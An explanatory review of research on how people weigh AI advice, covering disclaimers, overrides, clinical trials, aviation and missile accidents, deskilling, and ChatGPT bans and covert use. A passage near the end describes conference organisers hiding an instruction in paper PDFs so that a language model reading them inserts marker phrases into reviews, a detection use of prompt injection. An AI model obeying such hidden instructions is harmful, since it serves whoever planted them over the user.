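Psychologists debated this question about misinformation before they debated it about AI. Many had tested "inoculation", in which people learn about manipulation techniques, often through a game or a short video, before they see false stories. Participants then identified more false stories, and researchers counted this as success. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes a 2023 reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who pointed out that the studies had not accounted for participants also rejecting more true stories. When they corrected for this, inoculation appeared to make people more sceptical of news in general but no better at telling true from false.

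*A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), a later reanalysis that pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, came to the opposite conclusion. It found that inoculation games and videos both consistently helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news. The dispute may not be over, but this is good evidence that people can learn to judge news better. It is weaker support for disclaimers, which tell people to be on guard but, unlike inoculation, don't teach them what to look for.

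More general measures have a clearer drawback. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These interventions made people less likely to believe false claims but more sceptical of accurate information. Nahar and colleagues cite work by van der Meer and colleagues in which warnings reduced trust in authentic news, and work by Martel and Rand in which warning labels reduced belief in misinformation. Labels can more easily reduce that belief without side effects when they go only on false stories, as in Facebook's early efforts, because readers can then distinguish those stories from the rest, which a warning on every story would not help them do.

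Some of the lost belief in true news could come from study design. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, notes that general scepticism can increase when participants see more false items than true ones. Doubting most items is reasonable in that situation. The same objection applies to experiments on AI advice. Two-thirds of the answers in Nahar and colleagues' study contained fabrications, as did more than half of the scored suggestions in Beck and colleagues' study.

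Outside the laboratory the proportions are usually reversed, with true claims outnumbering false ones, so a stricter criterion makes people reject many more true claims than false ones. Suppose 5 news stories in 100 are false. The first warning in the opening example, which only makes people stricter, would prevent about one false belief and about 14 true ones per 100 stories. Chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong about 14% of the time in the test before the 2026 midterms. For every 100 such answers, the warning would make people reject about 3 more wrong ones and 13 more right ones. That may still be worthwhile for a registration deadline, which is easy to check elsewhere, but it isn't if people who reject a true story go on to believe something worse.

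People may need little encouragement to doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025), a meta-analysis of news judgments, found that participants tended to be sceptical of true news even without a warning, and more so when a headline appeared with a picture or was formatted as a social media post. This scepticism may be sensible if news on social media is less accurate, but many people already doubt too much, and a general warning pushes them further in that direction.

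### General reminders and specific ones

Companies, hospitals and public bodies have reasons to post disclaimers, because customers and patients tend to assume that an organisation's chatbot speaks for it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the evidence on whether people notice when such chatbots make things up. They found few studies of these chatbots and drew mostly on related research, including the experiments by Bo and colleagues and by Kıyak and colleagues. Of the measures they reviewed, general warnings were among the easiest for an organisation to adopt but had the weakest and most mixed effects. An organisation may also undo its own warning by advertising the chatbot as reliable.

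Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that a warning might change: whether people doubt an answer (scepticism), whether they check it, and whether they act on it (reliance). All 18 studies in their summary measured reliance, six also measured checking, and only two measured scepticism. So when a disclaimer fails, researchers seldom know whether people ignored it, felt suspicious but did nothing, or looked for a mistake and couldn't find one, even though each failure needs a different remedy.

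Spearing and colleagues ran an experiment that separates doubt from reliance, in which they warned people about AI as a source of information. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the warning lowered participants' general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims that AI had generated. That is close to the worst outcome for a strategy of blanket distrust.

Flawed AI advice can still mislead people after extensive teaching. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose suggestions were error-free for one group and contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for the other. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted it, and those who received flawed suggestions reasoned significantly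 worse. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

Information about where a system fails looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments in which Cabrera and colleagues told users what kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong. Across three tasks, people given these descriptions spotted more errors and relied on the AI more appropriately. Someone who knows that a tool misreads one type of table can check those tables closely and accept the rest, which she couldn't do if she knew only that the tool makes mistakes. But somebody first has to find the pattern of failures, and then keep the description up to date as the system changes.

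## Are decisions safer when people set AI advice aside?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers chose how often the advice was wrong. To find out whether people are safer without a machine's advice, researchers also need records of real decisions, and comparisons between people who have the advice, people who lack it and people who overrule it. Psychologists began making such comparisons with simple formulas long before modern AI.

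### Formulas against expert judgment

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions about people with a statistical formula's. The formula did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with making this question central to applied psychology.

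*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well.

Meehl allowed for exceptions. A formula might predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. However, people may see such exceptions where there are none. The studies that Meehl and Grove reviewed can't show how often this happens, because they mostly compared an expert working alone with a formula working alone, whereas most users of AI see its answer and then decide whether to overrule it.

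### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied managers who could overrule a hiring test, using data from 15 firms that introduced it for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more of these exceptions hired people who left sooner.

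Comparing workers hired as exceptions with green applicants hired in the normal way could have been misleading. The exceptions should be compared with the green applicants whom the manager turned down, and nobody knows how long those applicants would have stayed. Suppose that exceptions stay for 200 days on average, and green applicants hired in the normal way stay for 220. If the manager had learned in interviews that the applicants he turned down planned to move away, they might have stayed only 150 days, and the exceptions would have been good decisions.

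Most studies of overrides have a selection problem, because the decision determines which outcome anyone can observe. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan, and a doctor who operates doesn't learn how the patient would have done without surgery.

Hoffman and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing managers instead of workers. If managers mostly made exceptions because they had information the test didn't capture, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers, but they didn't. Green applicants whom a manager first passed over and later hired also stayed longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. Neither comparison is conclusive, because managers with unattractive jobs to fill may make more exceptions, and length of stay is only one sign of a good hire. But together they suggest that many exceptions were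 mistakes.

### Judges and a sepsis alarm

Randomising which cases come with advice deals with much of the selection problem. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge deciding whether to require cash bail saw a computed risk score in a randomly chosen part of the cases. The data covered 1,891 first arrests.

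The judge can make two kinds of error. Releasing someone without cash bail who then misses court or commits a crime is a visible error. Requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it is invisible. For each group of cases:

unnecessary cash bail = cash bail required − (people who would misbehave without it − people released without it who did misbehave)

Nobody knows how many people would misbehave without cash bail, but randomisation makes the number about the same in two groups of equal size. It therefore cancels out when the groups are compared:

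change in unnecessary cash bail = change in cash bail required + change in misbehaviour after release without it

Suppose that in 1,000 cases without the score, the judge requires cash bail 300 times, and 100 of the people released without cash bail misbehave. In 1,000 cases with the score, the judge requires cash bail 320 times, and 90 of the people released without it misbehave. The score has then prevented 10 visible errors and added 20 − 10 = 10 invisible ones, where the judge required cash bail from someone who would not have misbehaved without it.

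In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Following the score automatically would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made with or without it. It would also have led to more unnecessary cash bail for non-white people than for white people. Unlike the hiring managers, this judge did not make worse decisions by departing from the machine's advice.

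Ignoring an AI system can be dangerous even when it performs badly. Before anyone had evaluated it independently, hundreds of US hospitals were using a commercial model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a later evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. But roughly one alert in eight was real, so ignoring every alert could have led to deaths. Staff who distrusted the model would also still have had to find the cases it missed.

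### Why people with AI often do worse than the AI alone

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people working without AI.

The −0.23 result is therefore evidence mainly against giving people the final say on tasks where the AI is better than they are, not evidence for refusing AI advice. Adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better alone, but when the person was better, the combination tended to do better than either alone. A person who is good at a task is presumably also better at recognising bad advice about it. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they mostly involved weaker systems than people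 use now.

An example from Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, helps to explain these losses. An AI recommends one of two options in each of ten cases, and is right in seven. If a person follows it in seven cases and overrides it in three, the result depends on which three:

| Which recommendations the person overrides | Right decisions out of 10 |
|---|---|
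| **The three wrong ones** | 10 |
| **Three at random** | 5.8 on average |
| **Three right ones** | 4 |
| **None** | 7 |

When a decision has only two options, overriding the AI improves on always following it only if more than half of the overrides are correct. This is hard to achieve when the AI is usually right. If it is right 95% of the time, someone who overrides 10% of its recommendations will be correct in at most half of those overrides, even if they catch every error.

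### Doctors with and without language models

Some of the best evidence now comes from medicine, where researchers have randomly assigned doctors to work with or without a language model. In an early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases. Half could use only their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Access to the model made no significant difference to the physicians' scores, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group.

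Later trials were more favourable. Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians use an AI designed to work with them. Qazi and colleagues trained 60 physicians to use AI before testing them (*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*). Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, and showed some of them suggestions from GPT-5 (*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 2026).

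Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease before and after seeing an AI's answer and the sources it cited. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, had nine general cardiologists assess the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist worked with an AI and another worked without it. Specialists then reviewed the assessments without knowing which had been made with the AI.

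| Study | Measure | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Diagnostic accuracy | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on the design | 90% |
| Qazi and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning score | 43% | 71% | – |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Right diagnosis among top three | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Right answers | 71% | 83% | about 88% |
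| O'Sullivan and colleagues | Assessments with a clinically significant error | 24% | 13% | – |

The 88% for Chanda and colleagues' AI was calculated from the 192 questions they reported in enough detail, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two figures in its row.

Doctors with AI did better than doctors without it in every row, though the difference was not significant in the trial by Goh and colleagues. The AI alone did better still wherever there is a figure for it. In the kidney trial, rejecting good advice was a much bigger problem than accepting bad advice. Doctors started with a wrong answer in 178 cases where GPT-5 was right, and corrected only 85. Only one of their 69 correct first answers became wrong after they saw a wrong suggestion.

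The studies' designs may have exaggerated some of the gains. Bentegeac and colleagues did not give the comparison group other reference sources, so a textbook might have provided some of the same benefit. Their AI group also answered first without GPT-5's suggestions and got only 25% right, compared with 37% in the group without AI. Some participants may have tried less hard at first because they knew help was coming. If so, a before-and-after study like Chanda and colleagues' could make AI look more useful than it is.

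O'Sullivan and colleagues studied only nine cardiologists, and several of the researchers work for Google, which built the AI. The cardiologists reported that the AI probably made up something clinically important in 6.5% of cases. They still made about half as many significant errors with the AI as without it, and they could often get it to correct itself by questioning it.

Sánchez concluded that AI had improved detection in images but not open-ended reasoning, because the review included only one randomised trial of open-ended reasoning, by Goh and colleagues. The kidney and heart trials found benefits in open-ended cases too. But Sánchez gives a plausible reason why images are easier. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis may take as much work as making one.

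### What happened to patients

Written cases have tidy facts and usually one right answer, so they can't show what happens to real patients. Two large randomised trials come closer to showing this. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the first trial's final results for 105,934 Swedish women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software decided whether a scan needed one reader or two, and marked suspicious areas.

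Breast cancer screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it). According to Sánchez, AI also reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%. Refusing this system would have meant more work and more missed cancers. However, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many harmless cancers were treated.

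The second trial tested the assistant at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that 103 clinical officers worked with or without it, and 9,691 patients took part. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The interval around that estimate ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

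An earlier study at Penda by Korom and colleagues, covering 39,849 visits, found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but found no significant difference in how patients said they had fared. Better decisions may not measurably improve health when most patients recover anyway.

The trial also has unusually direct evidence about overrides. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the assistant had given its most serious kind of alert:

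| What the clinician did | Cases |
|---|---|
| **Followed the advice fully** | 195 |
| **Followed it partly** | 573 |
| **Did not follow it** | 232 |

The panel rated 92% of the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. It judged the clinicians' responses unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those included all 195 cases of full agreement with the advice, at least 521 of the 805 full or partial departures from it (65%) were unjustified.

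This is strong evidence that the clinicians set aside too much advice, although the panel relied on written records. A clinician may have known that a patient couldn't afford a test, or that the clinic had run out of a drug, without writing it down. Some of the 521 departures could therefore have been justified by facts missing from the records.

### When the advice is wrong

These averages cover both good and bad advice. To isolate the effect of bad advice, researchers have deliberately added errors to AI suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the scores from the previous section's trial of 44 physicians trained in AI literacy. Those who received unaltered suggestions scored 84.9%, and those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

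That difference shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but no group worked without AI, so we can't tell whether wrong advice is worse than no advice. A mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, has a similar limitation. Its 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings they believed came from an AI. The least experienced rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

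In a smaller study described by Sánchez, ten breast-screening readers in Britain examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Working without AI was clearly safer in those cases, but the researchers had deliberately included far more AI errors than a clinic would see.

People may follow bad advice as readily from a person as from an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Refusing AI advice therefore offers a doctor little protection if they ask an overconfident colleague instead.

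Chanda and colleagues' study allows a comparison between the harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice. In the 171 cases where the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, doctors adopted the right answer 64% of the time. In the 48 cases where the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the right answer 35% of the time. If those rates held elsewhere and all errors did equal harm, refusal would be better only when:

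cases where only the doctor is right > 1.8 × cases where only the AI is right

In the study, the second kind of case was 3.6 times as common as the first. The doctors would be better off without an AI only if it were considerably worse than they were. This condition changes if the errors the AI introduces are more dangerous than the ones it prevents.

The doctors were worse at rejecting wrong advice when the AI's cited sources seemed to support it. Those who had started with the right answer kept it 92% of the time if no source seemed to support the wrong one, but only 35% of the time (8 of 23 cases) if at least one did. Relying on the sources was reasonable, because the AI was right more often when its sources supported its answer (93% of the time, versus 66%). As in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a usually reliable cue misled people when it failed.

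### Does using AI erode skill?

Even if AI improves today's decisions, people who use it may become less able to work without it or notice its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced software to spot these growths. Sánchez reports that when these doctors worked without the software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

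*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections to the study. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many growths a doctor finds, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had lost skill.

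In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after their use of similar software, over 5,013 examinations. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
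| **Less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in the odds of finding a growth in either group between the first period and the last. For experienced doctors, the interval ran from 24% lower odds to 12% higher. Budzyń and colleagues had estimated 31% lower odds, which is outside that range, though the two studies counted different types of growth. The Norwegian study had no comparison group, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

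AI might help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software did better in later colonoscopies. The study used existing records and covered only six doctors, so this is weak evidence.

Evidence of harm is clearer for people who let a chatbot do a task for them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people solved problems with fractions. Some could ask an AI for the answer. When the researchers removed the AI without warning, those people did worse than the others on the same three problems and were less persistent. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles also did worse once it was gone, but participants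 chose whether to ask, so the weaker ones may have asked more. Both experiments measured effects only over a single short task.

Suppose the Polish result is right, and doctors find adenomas in 6 percentage points fewer patients when the software is off. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, similar software increased the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain of 14.4 points. If both figures applied to the same hospital, refusing the software would be better only if:

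share of examinations done without it > 14.4 / (14.4 + 6) = 71%

Another trial found no benefit from such software. If the software doesn't help, any loss of skill would leave the hospital worse off. Skill matters most when AI suddenly becomes unavailable, as ChatGPT did in Italy in 2023 when the regulator acted against it. Regular practice without AI might prevent the loss while giving up less than refusing AI altogether would.

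### Two accidents with opposite causes

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller, working alone, told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their plane's collision-avoidance system issued a command to climb, while the cargo plane's system issued a command to descend. Both planes descended because the Russian crew followed the controller's instruction instead of the system's, while the cargo crew followed their system. The planes collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

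The Russian crew had some reason to obey the controller. German investigators found that the rules for such conflicts were incomplete and partly contradictory. But the machine's advice was based on better information. The two planes' systems coordinated opposite manoeuvres, while the controller's radar picture was several seconds old and didn't show what the systems had advised. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow the system's instruction even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

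In the 2003 Iraq war, American crews operating the Patriot air defence system made the opposite mistake by acting on its wrong classifications. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both men on board. The system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and had received no signal identifying it as friendly. The crew had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and that the system would probably have reclassified the plane if the crew had waited. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

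Whether it is worse to follow wrong advice or to set aside right advice depends on how likely the advice is to be right in each case and how much harm each mistake would do.

At Überlingen, the system's advice was very likely to be right, and the crew had no time to check it. Ignoring it could be fatal, especially because the other plane's manoeuvre depended on their following it. A fixed rule to obey the system makes sense in those conditions.

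The Patriot crews risked severe harm even if they held fire, since a real missile could have killed them or the people they were protecting. But a missile was much less likely than the display suggested. A US Defense Science Board report counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft during the main fighting and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. If the system had recognised all nine missiles but mistaken one flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would have raised about eight false alarms, almost half the total.

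Distrusting every alarm would have left people exposed to the nine real missiles. The crews needed a way to identify doubtful alarms, such as a separate check on where friendly aircraft were flying, and enough time to use it. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system, whereas the aviation authorities had responded to Überlingen by giving pilots less discretion.

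## Do bans and disapproval reduce AI use or hide it?

Pilots and missile crews use the systems their employers install, but most office workers can open a chatbot on their own phones. A ban on AI may lead them to work without it or to use it in secret. Covert use means using AI while hiding it from an employer, teacher, editor or client, whether or not anyone has banned it. Comparisons between people with and without AI advice can predict a ban's effects only if people obey the ban.

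### Countries without legal access to ChatGPT

OpenAI doesn't let people in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries use ChatGPT, and China has added restrictions of its own. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) tested whether such limits work by looking for traces of ChatGPT in the abstracts of preprints, the papers scientists post online before a journal publishes them. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers took abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions.

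By August 2023, the classifier found signs of ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints. The figure was 11.1% for countries with legal access and 22.3% for China, where access was restricted. Bao and colleagues give the gap between restricted and other countries as "7.7%", which must mean percentage points. A 7.7% increase on 11.1% would give only 12%, far below the figure for China, which produced over 80% of the restricted countries' preprints. The classifier also flagged 2% to 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT existed, but these false positives were not consistently more common in restricted countries, so they can't explain the gap.

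The restrictions may have slowed people down at first, but in about the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, use did not differ significantly between countries with and without access. On one of the preprint servers, estimated use was 2.1 points lower in countries without access (95% interval from about 4.6 points lower to 0.4 points higher). Any such effect had disappeared by the time use was widespread. People in restricted countries could buy accounts, foreign phone numbers and connections through intermediary servers.

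Scientists in China may also have wanted ChatGPT more than scientists elsewhere because it helps them write in English. Bao and colleagues therefore compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and use was still 2.2 points higher where ChatGPT was restricted. That comparison can't show what Chinese scientists would have done with legal access, since demand may differ between China and South Korea for other reasons. The study is strong evidence that the restrictions failed to keep use low, but weaker evidence that they had no effect.

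These restrictions came mainly from OpenAI, so a scientist who evaded them broke its terms but did not necessarily defy a sceptical employer or editor. The study therefore tests whether a block works, not how people respond when those around them distrust AI.

### Italy's four-week ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban about four weeks later. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares programmers' work in Italy with programmers' work in Austria, France and Spain. It uses public records of more than 36,000 people on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, from the four working days before the ban began and the four after.

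Less experienced programmers, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did more and better work after the ban. In the ban's first two working days, they were about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before but did slightly less routine work, such as resolving reported problems. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been holding novices back. They cite a study in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time, but they acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have distracted novices.

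People still quote a fall of about 50% in Italian programmers' output. That figure comes from an earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). The 2024 version replaces it and finds no such fall.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a longer study of the same ban, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about novices. It followed 88,022 GitHub users and found that losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' productivity by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%.

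| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Compared Italy with** | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| **Period** | 4 working days before the ban and 4 after it began | 8 weeks before, 4 weeks during, 4 weeks after |
| **Less experienced programmers** | More and better output | Largest loss of productivity |
| **More experienced programmers** | Slightly less routine work | Mainly less learning and sharing of knowledge |

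Both results could be right. Novices may have worked faster for a few days without ChatGPT's mistakes, then got stuck on problems it would have helped them solve. The studies also measured output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted whether a person produced anything on a given day, so someone who contributed on more days but did less each day would count as more productive. Bonabi and colleagues covered a longer period, so their study is the better guide to the effects of a lasting ban, but both studies concern a 2023 chatbot much weaker than today's.

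The ban changed people's work, so it presumably kept some of them away from ChatGPT for a while. Others seem to have looked for a way round it. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Italian Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. The 2023 version of their paper also reports more use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, on the first working day after the ban. The later paper calls the evidence of workarounds tentative, and searching for a VPN doesn't prove that someone used ChatGPT. Programmers had little need to evade the ban because it didn't cover GitHub's AI coding assistant or rival chatbots.

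### No-AI rules for crowd workers and peer reviewers

Employers and editors usually can't block every AI tool, so they rely on asking people not to use them. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) tested such requests on people paid to do small online tasks. When nobody mentioned AI, about 30% of workers used a language model to summarise a text. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. Workers who were asked not to use one also left more essential information out of their summaries.

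A larger test comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where researchers review one another's papers. In 2026, ICML prohibited some reviewers from using language models. It let others use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge the work. Kim, Deng and colleagues randomly assigned one of the two rules to each of 1,920 reviewers who were willing to accept either (*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). They ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text.

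Pangram found signs of AI in 51.8% of reviews under the ban and 64.6% under the looser rule, so the ban reduced the share by about a fifth. The 51.8% figure may overstate how many reviewers broke the ban, because the ban allowed spelling and grammar checkers, some of which now contain language models. But Pangram seldom mistakes purely human writing for AI. In tests reported in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026), it flagged none of the reviews written before modern chatbots existed, although its developers may have trained it on some of them.

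In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. This is probably an underestimate, because the survey was voluntary, excluded people ICML had already caught, and drew disproportionately from ICML's top-rated reviewers. Those who admitted inappropriate use often blamed their workload, time pressure or uncertainty about where the line was. Among reviewers who hadn't used AI and explained why, 61.7% cited the rules and 21.5% cited doubts about AI's ability to do the work, so the rules seem to have deterred more people than distrust did.

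The ban made almost no difference to reviewers' scores or to which papers ICML accepted. Reviews under the looser rule were about 5% to 7% longer. The organisers who oversaw the reviews also rated these reviews slightly higher in one of two comparisons, with no difference found in the other.

These results don't show that AI had no influence on reviews, because the ban changed the behaviour of only some reviewers. When different reviewers assessed the same paper, the effect of the rule on scores was between −0.07 and +0.07 on a six-point scale (a 95% interval). If the rule affected scores only through the 12.8% of reviews that it made human-written, the effect on those reviews could be as large as:

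0.07 / 0.128 ≈ 0.55 points

A ban that many people ignore has little effect on outcomes and makes it hard to learn what the banned tool does.

### Catching people who break the rules

ICML did punish people who broke the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF, where a language model would read it but a person would not. The instruction was to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to write both by chance. The organisers caught 506 reviewers this way and rejected 497 papers that 398 of them had submitted.

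This method mostly catches careless reviewers who upload the PDF and paste the AI's answer into their review. Anyone who knew about the hidden text could remove it, and its use was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. ICML had about 11,300 reviewers under the ban, so it caught about 4.5% of them. If 22.5% of the rest also broke the ban, as the survey suggests, ICML caught about one in six of the reviewers who broke it.

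Rules that allow some AI use can lead to false accusations. Some conferences let reviewers use AI to polish their reviews but not to write them. Saha and colleagues found that the detectors Pangram and GPTZero each classified just over 3% of human-written, AI-polished reviews as AI-generated. At a conference with 75,000 reviews, a 3% error rate would mean 2,250 false accusations if every reviewer wrote their own reviews and polished them with AI. A complete ban removes the need to distinguish polishing from writing, but reviewers who only polish may then escape detection.

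In the ICML survey, 36.5% of reviewers under the looser rule admitted at least one prohibited use, such as having AI suggest criticisms or draft part of the review, compared with 22.5% of those under the complete ban. The comparison isn't randomised, because many reviewers had chosen their rule, and those who liked AI mostly chose the looser one. Even so, it counts against the idea that people are more likely to break strict rules than lenient ones.

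Conferences have also made rules for authors. ICLR, another machine learning conference, requires authors to disclose their use of language models and said it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed use. Saha and colleagues report that one NeurIPS track rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) for substantial AI use in 2026. Neither case had a comparison group, so nobody knows how many more authors would have relied on AI without the rules.

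### How many people hide their use at work?

Surveys of covert AI use give very different figures. *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports on a survey of 25,000 people in the UK, in which almost one in ten had used a tool at work that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites much higher figures from two international studies, a 2025 survey of about 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, and a 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn. *'Intentionally hide using AI'* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives an even higher figure for banned tools, which seems to come from PagerDuty, a software company.

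| Source of figure | What people admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Deloitte** | Using a tool their employer had banned or would disapprove of | Almost 10% |
| **Melbourne and KPMG** | Using AI in ways that broke their employer's policy | 44% |
| **Melbourne and KPMG** | Avoiding revealing when they had used AI | 61% |
| **Microsoft and LinkedIn** | Reluctance to admit using AI for their most important tasks | 52% |
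| **Microsoft and LinkedIn** | Bringing their own AI tools to work | 78% |
| **PagerDuty (apparently)** | Secretly using banned tools | 66% |

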